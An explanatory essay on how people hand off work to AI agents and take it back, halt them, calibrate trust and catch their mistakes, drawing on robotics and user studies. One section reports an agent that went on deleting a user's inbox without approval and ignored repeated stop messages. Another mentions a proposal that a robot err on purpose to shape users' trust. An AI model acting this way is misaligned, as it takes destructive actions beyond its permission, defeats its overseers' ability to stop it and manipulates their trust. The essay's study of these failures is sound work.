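5. **Take account of the user's changes on resuming.** The agent compares the folder with its record from the handoff. If the user has renamed the archive or moved two drafts back, it changes its plan to fit.

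The procedure takes an agent a few seconds to carry out and the user perhaps 20 seconds to read. The hardest part is reporting accurately in the second step, so the agent should get the counts from the file system.

### What a halt leaves running

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and inexpensive. An aircraft in flight can't just be shut down, because someone or something has to keep it stable. An agent tidying a folder can easily be stopped, but some of an agent's other work is more like flying an aircraft.

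Stopping an agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already made, for example. If it stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, the user may see the invoice listed as unpaid and pay it again. The agent should check with the bank whether the payment went through before it reports anything. If the bank can't tell yet, the agent should put the invoice on the half-done list.

An agent may also hold a lock, a marker that prevents other programs from changing a file or record while one program is using it. If the agent halts while holding a lock on a company's customer records and the user is away for three hours, nobody else can update those records in that time. The agent should complete or cancel its change and release the lock before waiting for the user.

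An agent that pauses has to tell any other agent that is waiting for its work. Suppose a second agent needs the list of archived drafts to update an index. If the list doesn't arrive, the second agent may start over or go ahead with last week's list. A halt also has to reach any program the paused agent has started, because a script that deletes files will keep deleting them after the language model has stopped producing text.

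A tool's designer can prepare for most interruptions by specifying, for each kind of action, whether the agent should finish it, reverse it or leave it unfinished when someone calls a halt. Some actions are too fast for a handoff to help. If an agent can send 1,000 emails in ten seconds, a user can't react in time, so the email software has to enforce a limit. Bainbridge similarly argued that failures in an industrial plant that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

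### An agent that didn't stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directed safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of OpenClaw, an agent that was working on her email. It ran on her Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. In posts that Willison quotes, Yue says she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

This had worked well on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, the shortening of an agent's accumulated text. She says her original instruction was lost in the process.

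Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again in capital letters. Meanwhile, the agent was running commands to trash every email in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep, and to repeat this until the old emails were gone. Yue ran to the computer. She later told the agent that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on the machine, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

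Accounts of the damage differ. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*.

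The agent didn't complete the first step, which was to stop. The lost instruction can explain why it began deleting emails without approval, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop. Her messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its run, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Either way, she had no way to stop the agent from her phone that didn't depend on the model.

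Such a stop control is simple. The scaffold refuses all further tool calls and ends any command that is still running, whatever the model writes. But the user has to be able to reach the control, and Yue could stop the agent only from a computer in another place. An agent that acts every three seconds takes 60 actions in the three minutes her messages cover, and a single looping command can empty an inbox.

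The agent also skipped the later steps of the procedure. Once it had stopped, Yue needed a list of the emails it had removed and a way to restore them. In the exchange that IBTimes UK quotes, the agent admitted that it had broken her instruction, apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise was more text in the same conversation, so another compaction could remove it too. A mail tool that couldn't delete anything without approval would have been safer, because the software would have enforced the rule even if the conversation no longer contained it.

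### Coming back to an agent in the background

In most handoffs, the user simply returns from other work and has to find out what the agent has done. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sidekick*, built a system for this and tested it with 30 people. Participants did arithmetic while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet, with two mistakes planted in each column of 16. A wrong score lost participants four times as many points as a correct one earned, so it was worth checking the agent's work.

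Sidekick showed the agent's progress in a small window, which turned from green to yellow, orange and red as errors accumulated. The agent paused automatically when the window turned red. When a participant came back to the spreadsheet, Sidekick replayed the agent's recent actions with a spoken summary, and the agent stayed paused until the replay finished. Participants in the two comparison conditions had either an ordinary chat or a chat with a small window of text.

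With Sidekick, participants left an average of 1.31 mistakes in the spreadsheet, compared with 2.51 with the chat alone and 2.32 with the text window. They didn't check the agent significantly more often or for longer. Their arithmetic scores didn't differ significantly either, so the improvement apparently didn't make them worse at their main task.

People who used the plain chat scored significantly better than they did without an agent, but people who used the text window didn't. The window's colour never changed, and one participant said this "made it seem everything was fine". Others found they couldn't read the text while doing sums.

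The experiment tested all of Sidekick's features together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from halting the agent during the replay. Twenty-one participants said the colours helped, which suggests that knowing when to come back mattered at least as much as the halt. Some also found Sidekick distracting, and its lead over the plain chat in total score wasn't statistically significant.

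The sessions lasted only eight minutes, and participants checked on the agent about every 40 seconds. A user who returns after three hours has forgotten far more. An agent that acts every three seconds takes 3,600 actions in that time, and replaying them at one second per action would take an hour. After a long run, a summary organized by result would probably be more useful than one organized by time. The user could see which files have changed and which decisions are still open, then replay only the part that looks wrong.

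### Working at the same time

A handoff assumes that either the person or the agent is in charge. They can also work together on the same document. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied professional designers who shared a canvas with an agent in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. The agent appeared on the canvas as a small character, so designers could see where it was working.

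In the first study, ten designers wanted to join in at many points. The agent tracked changes to the canvas but not who had made them, so it sometimes misread or undid what the designer had just done. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening because they had learned that the agent wouldn't take account of their changes, which the last step of the handoff procedure requires.

Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO, which kept separate records of what it and the designer had done. It changed its plan only when the designer's actions conflicted with the plan or suggested a new direction. Twelve designers used it for two tasks and, a couple of days later, explained their choices in interviews while watching recordings of their work. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each of which ran from a request until the agent finished or the designer stopped it. A designer could take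 several actions in one turn, so the percentages for different actions add up to more than 100%.

| What the designer did | Share of turns | When designers tended to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70.2% | They didn't yet know what it could do, or wanted to time their own work to fit |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.4% | They knew what it could do and had more important work |
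| Worked alongside it | 33.7% | They had no other work and found it easier to show than to explain |
| Gave it new instructions | 26.7% | They had other work and expected words to be enough |
| Stopped it | 7.1% | They weren't sure how to correct it, or thought it couldn't do the task |

In 29.8% of turns, designers left the agent alone the whole time. This preference for handing off changed as they finished their own work, when they went back to watching the agent and sometimes joined in. Some noticed a problem but left it because they were busy and correcting the agent seemed a burden, so designers who didn't intervene didn't always approve of what the agent was doing.

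Designers joined in to correct the agent's mistakes, but also to see a result sooner, adjust fine details such as spacing, or try an idea that the agent's unfinished work had given them. Some completed a part of the job that the agent hadn't reached yet. Others copied its half-finished design and developed the copy separately while the agent continued with the original. A more reliable agent would need less correction, but designers would still have the other reasons to step in.

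Son and colleagues didn't test whether working together produced better designs than taking turns. CLEO also differed from the first agent in other ways, such as having a stop button, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the separate records. A design canvas also suits this kind of work unusually well, because people can see at a glance what has changed.

Interpreting an edit is harder than detecting one. If the user drags a draft out of the archive while the agent is still filing others, the user may mean the change for that draft alone or for every draft with a lawyer's comments. Son and colleagues recommend that agents consider how broadly the user meant an edit to apply before applying it elsewhere. Here, the agent could leave the draft where the user put it and ask about the others.

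### Keeping the skill to take over

Even a well-executed handoff fails if the user doesn't know how to do the work. Bainbridge observed that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the time, and that there was some concern about later generations, who would lack that practice. Similarly, a new employee who has always left budget filing to an agent has had no occasion to learn what someone who has filed the company's budgets for years knows, such as which oddly named draft the auditors rely on.

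Bainbridge's argument about knowledge applies to office software, though much of the argument about physical skill, such as the timing of adjustments to a plant, doesn't. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Explanations alone are a weak substitute. But Bainbridge was reasoning from process control, so the argument doesn't establish how much knowledge users of software agents lose. An employer could measure this by having staff do a sample task without the agent every few months.

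Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. For an agent's user, that might mean doing one task in ten without help, which gives up a tenth of the time the agent saves. This would be a waste for renaming files but reasonable for work the user may have to take over if the agent fails. Working alongside an agent, as the designers did, probably gives the user some practice without a separate exercise.

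Bainbridge recommended simulators where operators can't practice on the real process. Simulators can't reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so the training has to cover general ways to diagnose problems. Written procedures aren't enough, because the operator is there to handle the cases they leave out.

Users need more deliberate practice as the automation improves. If a user gives an agent ten tasks a week and one in 20 fails, the user has to rescue a task about every two weeks and stays in practice. If one in 2,000 fails, the first rescue comes after nearly four years on average, and the user may never have done that task without the agent.

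## Keeping trust in line with reliability

The longer a machine goes without failing, the less people check it. That is reasonable up to a point, because checking a result that is almost certainly right wastes time. But users can easily end up trusting a machine more or less than its record on a particular kind of task justifies. Robot experiments show both errors. These misjudgments are harder to notice with software agents, because the agents' mistakes often look like finished work.

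### Feeling trust and acting on it

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls over-reliance on automation *misuse* and under-reliance *disuse*. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

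Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by recording whether people accept, check or override the machine's work.

People's trust in a machine can differ from their reliance on it. An operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. They complained about its maths but used it because no other help was available at two in the morning. Someone who gives an agent a low trust score on a questionnaire may therefore still use its work unchecked. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers often blur the distinction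 by using the same measure, such as how often people follow a machine's advice, for both trust calibration and appropriate reliance.

### One level of trust for two kinds of task

Suppose a user gives an agent 100 tasks, most of them routine:

| | Tasks | Success rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 | 98% | 1.8 |
| Unusual | 10 | 60% | 4.0 |
| All | 100 | 94.2% | 5.8 |

A user who thinks the agent is "about 94% reliable" is right on average, but trusts it slightly too little on routine tasks and far too much on unusual ones. Checking only the ten unusual tasks could catch 4 of the 5.8 errors, or 69%, while checking ten tasks at random would catch about 10%.

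Lee and See call this *functional specificity*, meaning how much a person's trust in a machine varies across the things it does. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly argues that designers should help people recognise when a system is more or less reliable, instead of trying to raise or lower their average trust.

Users learn this slowly from experience. If the first 20 tasks include two unusual ones, the agent has a 25% chance of getting all 20 right. A user who sees one or two errors still can't tell whether they are related to the type of task.

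### Following a robot that had lost its way

In the best-known experiment on over-reliance on robots, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*) had a guide robot lead people to a meeting room, then staged a fire. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half had just seen it perform badly.

*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, describes how a hidden researcher controlled the robot. On some trips, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. While each participant sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

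The project had 42 volunteers. Those who saw the robot stop and heard an experimenter say it had broken down followed it too. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

In earlier computer simulations, people hadn't trusted a robot that had already made mistakes. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that feeling in danger may increase over-reliance, or that people may shift responsibility onto the robot. Another possible explanation is that the volunteers were relying on the researchers as much as on the robot. Most of them were students, and the researchers had already asked them to follow this robot once.

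People rarely use software agents in emergencies such as fires, but they are often in a hurry. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people interviewed about their everyday AI use said they checked less when they were short of time.

### How trust falls and recovers

The timing of a failure affects how much trust people lose. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) summarises work by Desai and others in which a drop in a robot's reliability hurt trust more the earlier it came. When the robot warned people before a possible drop, their trust ratings didn't fall. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that a questionnaire at the end of a session can hide how trust changed along the way.

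How a failure looks may also matter. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, asked 326 people to bet $2 either on a robot arm putting a plastic bottle in the bin or on a coin toss. The researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence in it into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). Participants then watched a video of the robot and bet again. The table shows how the score changed after each kind of failure.

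| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle along without grasping it | −3.40 |
| Froze on the way to the bottle | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

The robot lost more trust when it fumbled or froze than when it smoothly did the wrong thing. Of the people who saw it throw away the thermos, 42% thought it had succeeded. Only about 30 people saw each video, and Violette and colleagues call the evidence for a difference between the failures weak (q = 0.068 after correcting for multiple tests). The owner of the thermos might have judged the robot more harshly.

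Trust recovered after people watched the robot succeed, which is appropriate if the fault is gone, but trust can also recover while the fault remains. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a bathing-assistance robot fell when it began making errors, then returned almost to its starting level even though the errors continued.

Researchers have also tried to repair trust with words. Nayyar and Wagner's *When Should a Robot Apologize* (2018) found that delayed attempts to repair trust worked better than early ones. However, *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023) describes the evidence on apologies, denials and promises as mixed. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's expressions made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its abilities.

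An apology doesn't make a machine more reliable, so it improves calibration only if the user's trust has fallen too far. When an agent with a 60% success rate on unusual tasks fails at one, some loss of trust is justified. The study of robot expressions more usefully suggests that, after repeated errors, a robot should start asking a person to confirm its decisions.

### The robot that people corrected too often

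*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* found that people supervised an able robot more closely than a clumsy one, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Each of the 60 participants watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes in matching holes, and could push the arm to correct it. Without correction, the clumsy robot would have succeeded in 25% of trials and the able one in 75%.

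| | Weak robot | Able robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials heading for failure | 48 of 64 | 16 of 64 |
| Failures people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes people "corrected" anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Wrong decisions per person (calculated from the rows above) | 5.7 | 5.2 |

People made about the same number of wrong decisions with either robot, but they let the weak robot fail and interfered needlessly with the able one. The researchers suggest that people expected more of the able robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, while giving the weak one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness could also have played a part, since the weak robot needed three times as many corrections.

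Different participants saw the arm move legibly, predictably or misleadingly. The type of motion had no significant effect on how accurately they judged whether to step in, although ten people per combination is too few to rule out a modest benefit. When the motion was legible or predictable, people corrected the able robot about a second sooner than the weak one.

These participants had nothing else to do, could watch every failure develop, and thought they would earn more for each success. Even the capable robot was heading for failure in a quarter of its attempts. Users have far less reason to stay alert when an agent fails at one routine task in 50.

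The result is also a warning for *trust-aware planning*, in which a robot takes its user's trust into account when choosing actions. The robot keeps an estimate of how much the user trusts it. For each possible action, it predicts whether the user will step in and how the outcome will change their trust, then picks the sequence with the best expected result. For example, the arm that never fails with the mug but drops one glass in five could fetch the mug first to build trust if the user keeps stopping it unnecessarily. If the user looks away too soon, it could pause before the glass and ask them to watch.

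Such a plan depends on an accurate model of the user. Software that assumed people correct a trusted robot less would have made the wrong prediction in the experiment with the shapes. Building trust with easy tasks can also mislead users, because fetching a mug safely is no evidence that the robot can fetch the glass safely. The researchers suggest that an able robot might occasionally make a deliberate, low-stakes mistake so that people interfere less. This would be strange for a software agent, because it can tell the user which tasks it tends to get wrong.

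### Mistakes that look like success

Many of a software agent's mistakes are more like the thermos in the bin than the fumbled bottle. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people catch such mistakes. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed an automatic check on two, and on the other two passed the check but had a silent defect that broke a requirement. Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

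Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they didn't fix.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required check, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but didn't recognise it in five of them.

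People who delegated work to agents often were no better at finding defects. Skill in Python did help, with success rates of 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Anthropic's more experienced users interrupt its coding agent more often, but the finding about delegation is a reason not to assume they also catch more of its mistakes.

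Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but one of 11 that came after a failed check and then one correct task. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the pattern is tentative.

The 39% isn't a general rate either, since it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and some participants said the stakes felt low. Still, the earlier example assumed that users find every error in the work they check. If they find 39% of them, checking the ten unusual tasks catches 27% of all errors instead of 69%.

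People also accept flawed plans. In He and colleagues' experiment with six everyday tasks, three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed. Between 75% and 97% of participants judged each sound plan correctly, but only 3% to 27% judged each flawed one correctly. The average score was 50%, which is what someone would get by trusting all six. Letting people edit the plan or approve each step didn't improve their judgement.

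These figures overstate the problem in one respect. He and colleagues counted any plan that got less than full marks as flawed, but the agent carried out one of these plans correctly 78% of the time without help, so trusting it wasn't foolish. The figures also understate the problem. When the agent worked alone on a task about a trip to Japan, 81% of participants trusted its plan, which was sound, but the agent got the right result only 6% of the time. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very weak model by current standards. Newer agents write better plans, but the flaws that remain may be harder to spot.

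Revising a plan may make people trust it more without giving them good reason to. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found signs that people trusted a plan more after the model that produced it had refined it, although they were no better at judging whether it was right.

### What explanations change

Explanations should help users tell good results from bad ones, but in several recent experiments they mainly made people agree with the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased reliance but not accuracy. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models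 with Varied Explanations* (2026), even explaining why the AI was uncertain did not change over-reliance.

More agreement isn't necessarily bad. If a user treated the results of the 100 tasks the way people who were given explanations treated advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they would reject about 24 correct results and catch about two of the 5.8 errors. With an agent that is right 94% of the time, under-reliance like this would do much more damage than over-reliance.

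Explanations can also help people match their trust in an AI to its reliability. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
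| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw a language model's explanation agreed with the AI more often when it was right and also caught more of its errors. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone. This may be because they were answering logic questions, where an explanation sets out an argument and the reader has everything needed to check it. A list of an agent's assumptions also gives its user something to check, while a statement like "I reviewed the files carefully" doesn't, and might not be true.

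### Stated confidence

The probabilities in the LSAT experiment didn't improve accuracy. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an AI's confidence also only weakly predicted whether people switched their answers, although the quality of its explanation made a considerable difference. But the same paper cites earlier medical research in which doctors' diagnoses improved when an AI showed its confidence.

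*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that agents' estimates of their own confidence can still be poorly calibrated and may mislead users. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence.

Calibration isn't enough, however. An agent that claimed 94% confidence on every one of the 100 tasks would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its user couldn't tell which ones to check. If it instead claimed 98% on the routine tasks and 60% on the unusual ones, it would be just as well calibrated and much more useful. Lee and See use *resolution* to mean how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability, and a confidence display needs the same property.

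Users must also be able to improve on what the agent did. If the agent got six of the ten unusual tasks right and a user working alone would get five, redoing all ten would leave one fewer correct result. In that case, a low confidence score is a reason to ask a colleague rather than take over.

### Track records and prompts to check

A developer could show users how often the agent has succeeded at similar tasks instead of asking the agent how confident it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes research on whether these success rates would calibrate users' trust better than the agent's own statements.

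Users can't easily collect these figures themselves. Someone who gives an agent ten tasks a week will see about 13 unusual ones in three months. If the agent gets eight of them right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 82%. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the user would have to start again. Lee and See call keeping up with such changes *temporal specificity*. A software update can change a robot arm too, but developers of language models release new ones every few months. A developer with 1,000 checked results from many users could estimate the rate to within about three percentage points and repeat the test for each new model.

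The programming experiment offers some indirect support for showing people results. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the next. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. They had also had more practice by then, which may explain part of the improvement. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, so a questionnaire about confidence would not have detected the improvement.

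A separate track record for each type of task works only if someone can tell the types apart in advance. "Tidy the Alder folder" looks routine until the agent reaches the draft with the lawyer's comments. If software recognised only half of the unusual tasks, checking those would catch at most two of the 5.8 errors, or 34%. The agent may therefore have to flag a task partway through, when it finds what makes the task unusual.

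Another remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which over-reliance fell when people had to engage with an explanation before deciding. But a mere reminder to check would probably have done little for the programmers, most of whom were already checking. If it appeared on every task, people might also click through it, as they do with approval prompts.

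A more specific prompt might help. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems point out which requirements the existing checks don't cover, though they didn't test this idea. For the billing code, the prompt could be: "The example contains no refund. Try a charge and an equal refund, and see whether the balance is zero."

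## Testing whether people and agent work well together

People still accepted many wrong results when they had editable plans or clearer traces, though both features sounded helpful. A prompt that tells users what to check may also fail, and a designer can find out whether such a feature works only by watching people use it. Roboticists have developed several measures for this, and most have a counterpart for software agents.

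| Measure in robotics | Counterpart for a software agent | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a person infers the goal | Steps or seconds until the user can say what the agent is going to do | The answer may be wrong, or come too late to stop a fast agent |
| Pausing midway to ask what the machine is doing | Freezing the agent before an important step and asking what it will do next | The question makes people pay attention when they otherwise might not |
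| Total time | Time from the instruction until the user accepts the result | Missing a mistake makes the task look shorter |
| User effort, such as joystick movement | Messages, edits, approvals and time spent reading | Less effort may mean good delegation or lapsed attention |
| Idle time | Time the user spends waiting for the agent, or the agent for the user | An agent that never waits may be failing to ask |
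| Fluency scales, on which people rate how smoothly they worked with the robot | The same ratings for the agent | Work can feel smooth because nobody noticed a mistake |

Suppose a user sends an agent ten messages per task in the first week and two in the fourth. The user may have learned to give better instructions, or may have stopped checking the agent's work. The message count can't distinguish these cases, but planting a mistake in the work would, because a user who has stopped checking would miss it.

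Robot studies show why one measure isn't enough. In the 2015 comparison, people were faster with hindsight optimisation but tended to prefer blending. Liu and colleagues' legible arm needed less steering but took longer. The tea makers misremembered what they had expected of the robot, so their ratings of its predictability were unreliable. None of the six measures in the table shows whether the result was right, so a test also has to count the mistakes people catch and the good work they reject.

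### Scores that disagree

Calculating a score from a robot's movement would take less work than asking people about it. Researchers have proposed many such scores for legibility, and they usually test a new one by generating the path that scores best and comparing it with a path from another method. Comparing every pair of ten methods this way would take 45 experiments, each covering only the few paths those two methods produced.

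*A new approach to evaluating legibility* avoids this by using paths that none of the methods generated. The researchers designed eight movements by hand for a robot arm reaching for one of three coloured objects, and made four video clips of each, ending 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through. Each of 640 people watched the four clips of one movement and guessed the target after each clip. The researchers measured a clip's legibility as the share of correct guesses and compared it with the scores from ten methods. Others can reuse the guesses to test new methods.

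Most scores agreed only moderately with people's guesses, with correlations of around 0.5 in size. Even that may overstate the agreement, because people generally guess better after seeing more of a movement, so a score could do fairly well just by rising over time. The method that agreed best calculates its score from people's guesses, so it doesn't save the work of collecting them.

Some scores had a negative correlation because they subtracted points for long paths, and the later clips showed longer paths that were also easier to interpret. This is partly a result of the test's design, since a designer would normally compare complete paths to the same object. But it also shows that a sensible penalty can outweigh what a score is meant to measure.

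The scores were also inconsistent with each other. Dragan and Srinivasa's score matched people's guesses about as well as most of the others did, but its correlation with those scores was only low or medium. This is unsurprising, because two scores that each have a correlation of 0.5 with people's guesses can have any correlation from −0.5 to 1 with each other. The scores may capture different parts of what makes a movement clear, in which case a designer who picks one will improve only the part it captures.

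In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated movements from one of three angles. The angle changed how often they guessed correctly, but all but one of the formulas gave a movement the same score from every angle. A score calculated from an agent's action trace would have the same limitation, because an accountant and a new employee may understand the same trace differently. The method should transfer well. Researchers could cut a fixed set of traces at several points, ask different kinds of users what the agent will do next, and use the answers to check any proposed score.

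### Searching for failures automatically

An experiment with people can cover only a few situations. In 2020, Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a computer search to test thousands, varying both the scene and the simulated user's behaviour. Each scenario specified where two bottles stood and how far the simulated user strayed sideways, up to 5 cm, at five points on the way to one of them. Each simulation ran for up to ten seconds, and a slower finish counted as a worse failure.

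A search for the single worst scenario would probably find a user who always pushes the wrong way, which is of little use to a designer. Fontaine and Nikolaidis instead used a method called MAP-Elites, which fills a grid with different failures. In one version, the rows are distances between the bottles and the columns are amounts of error in the user's steering. The search works as follows:

1. Run 100 random scenarios and place each in the cell that matches its distance and steering error.
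2. Pick a saved scenario at random and slightly change the bottles' positions and the user's path.
3. Run the new scenario and find its cell.
4. Save it if the cell is empty or if it is slower than the scenario already there.
5. Repeat from the second step.

After 10,000 scenarios, this search had filled 63% of the grid. Random sampling filled 48%, and a standard optimiser that looked for the worst failures filled 39%. Random sampling rarely produces a user who steers almost perfectly, because all five errors have to be small at once. The chance that every error is under 1 cm is about three in 10,000. Yet the most surprising failure the search found, in which hindsight optimisation got stuck at the front bottle, happened with nearly perfect steering.

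Another search placed an obstacle between the robot arm and a single goal, so that the software couldn't guess the wrong goal. It kept scenarios with and without collisions in separate grids. This search produced the crashes from blending that Trautman had predicted. Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute the few collisions that occurred under hindsight optimisation to delays in the simulator. With that method, however, when the goal was directly behind the obstacle, the arm sometimes alternated between reaching for the goal and backing away until time ran out.

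In the saved scenarios without a collision, blending took 7.95 seconds on average and hindsight optimisation took 6.70. These are averages of the slowest cases the search found, so they don't show how long either method usually takes. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

A designer could search for the Alder agent's failures in a similar way. The rows might show how many files have misleading names, and the columns might show how vague the instruction is. Each cell would hold the scenario in which the agent wrongly changed the most files. A language model may act differently each time, so the designer would have to run each scenario several times and average the results.

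### Test environments for people and agents

Tests of language-model agents have usually measured whether the agent finishes a task. *CollabBench* (2026) notes that most game-based evaluations still rely only on scores or success rates. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) measured more of the collaboration. In its tests, a person and an agent planned trips, wrote surveys of related research or analysed tables of data in a shared workspace where either could act at any time.

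One of their measures, initiative entropy, describes how evenly the two share the lead. If p is the share of leading messages that come from the person, then:

initiative entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The measure is 1 when each side sends half of the messages that take the lead and 0.47 when one side sends 90% of them. A high value can be a bad sign, because a person who keeps having to rescue the agent also takes the lead often.

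In 150 sessions with 99 people, participants preferred the joint result to what an agent produced alone 86% of the time for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research surveys. Communication broke down in 65% of sessions. In one type of breakdown, the agent worked without telling the person what it was doing. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the kinds of failure are probably more informative than the percentages.

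*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies how much a simulated person takes part in 397 tasks, including customer service, coding and research. Its measures include whether the agent's questions were necessary, whether it used the feedback it received, and whether it asked permission for the right actions. The quality of questions is scored only in runs where the agent asked any, so an agent that asks one good question in 100 runs could get a perfect score. The paper therefore also reports how often agents asked.

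Whether collaboration helps can also depend on how success is measured. GPT-4.1 completed three of 31 airline tasks when it worked with a simulated person and five when it worked alone. But its average score for partial completion was higher with the simulated person, at 57% compared with 46%. A customer who needed a finished booking would care more about the number of tasks completed.

Averages can hide changes in individual tasks too. On the research tasks, GPT-4.1 passed 20 of 30 when it and the simulated person worked as equal partners, and 21 when the person volunteered information early. With early information, it passed eight tasks it had failed as an equal partner and failed seven it had passed. Each task ran only once per arrangement, so some of those changes may be chance. A designer should still look at which tasks changed, because early information may help with some kinds of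 work and disrupt others.

For *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals as they did their own work with an agent, mostly Claude. Annotators tracked 692 of the agent's outputs and found that people used 66% unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. In legal work, they modified 41%. Many of these decisions happened outside the chat window, as when an architect rebuilt a floor plan in design software, so the agent's logs would not have recorded them. The share of outputs that people use unchanged is a convenient measure, but it has the same weakness as low effort, because someone may use an output without checking it.

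Hayati and colleagues also tested whether AI models could predict from the recordings how satisfied people were. No model had a smaller average error than always guessing 5 out of 5, the most common rating. GPT-6 Astra's predictions had the highest correlation with people's ratings, at 0.38. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted an average of 4.83 for steps that people had rated 1 and 4.95 for steps they had rated 5, so a designer who used it as a judge would hardly notice a failed collaboration.

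### How closely simulated users match people

Most large tests use language models to play the user because people are slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, and succeeded 77.8% of the time with the easiest.

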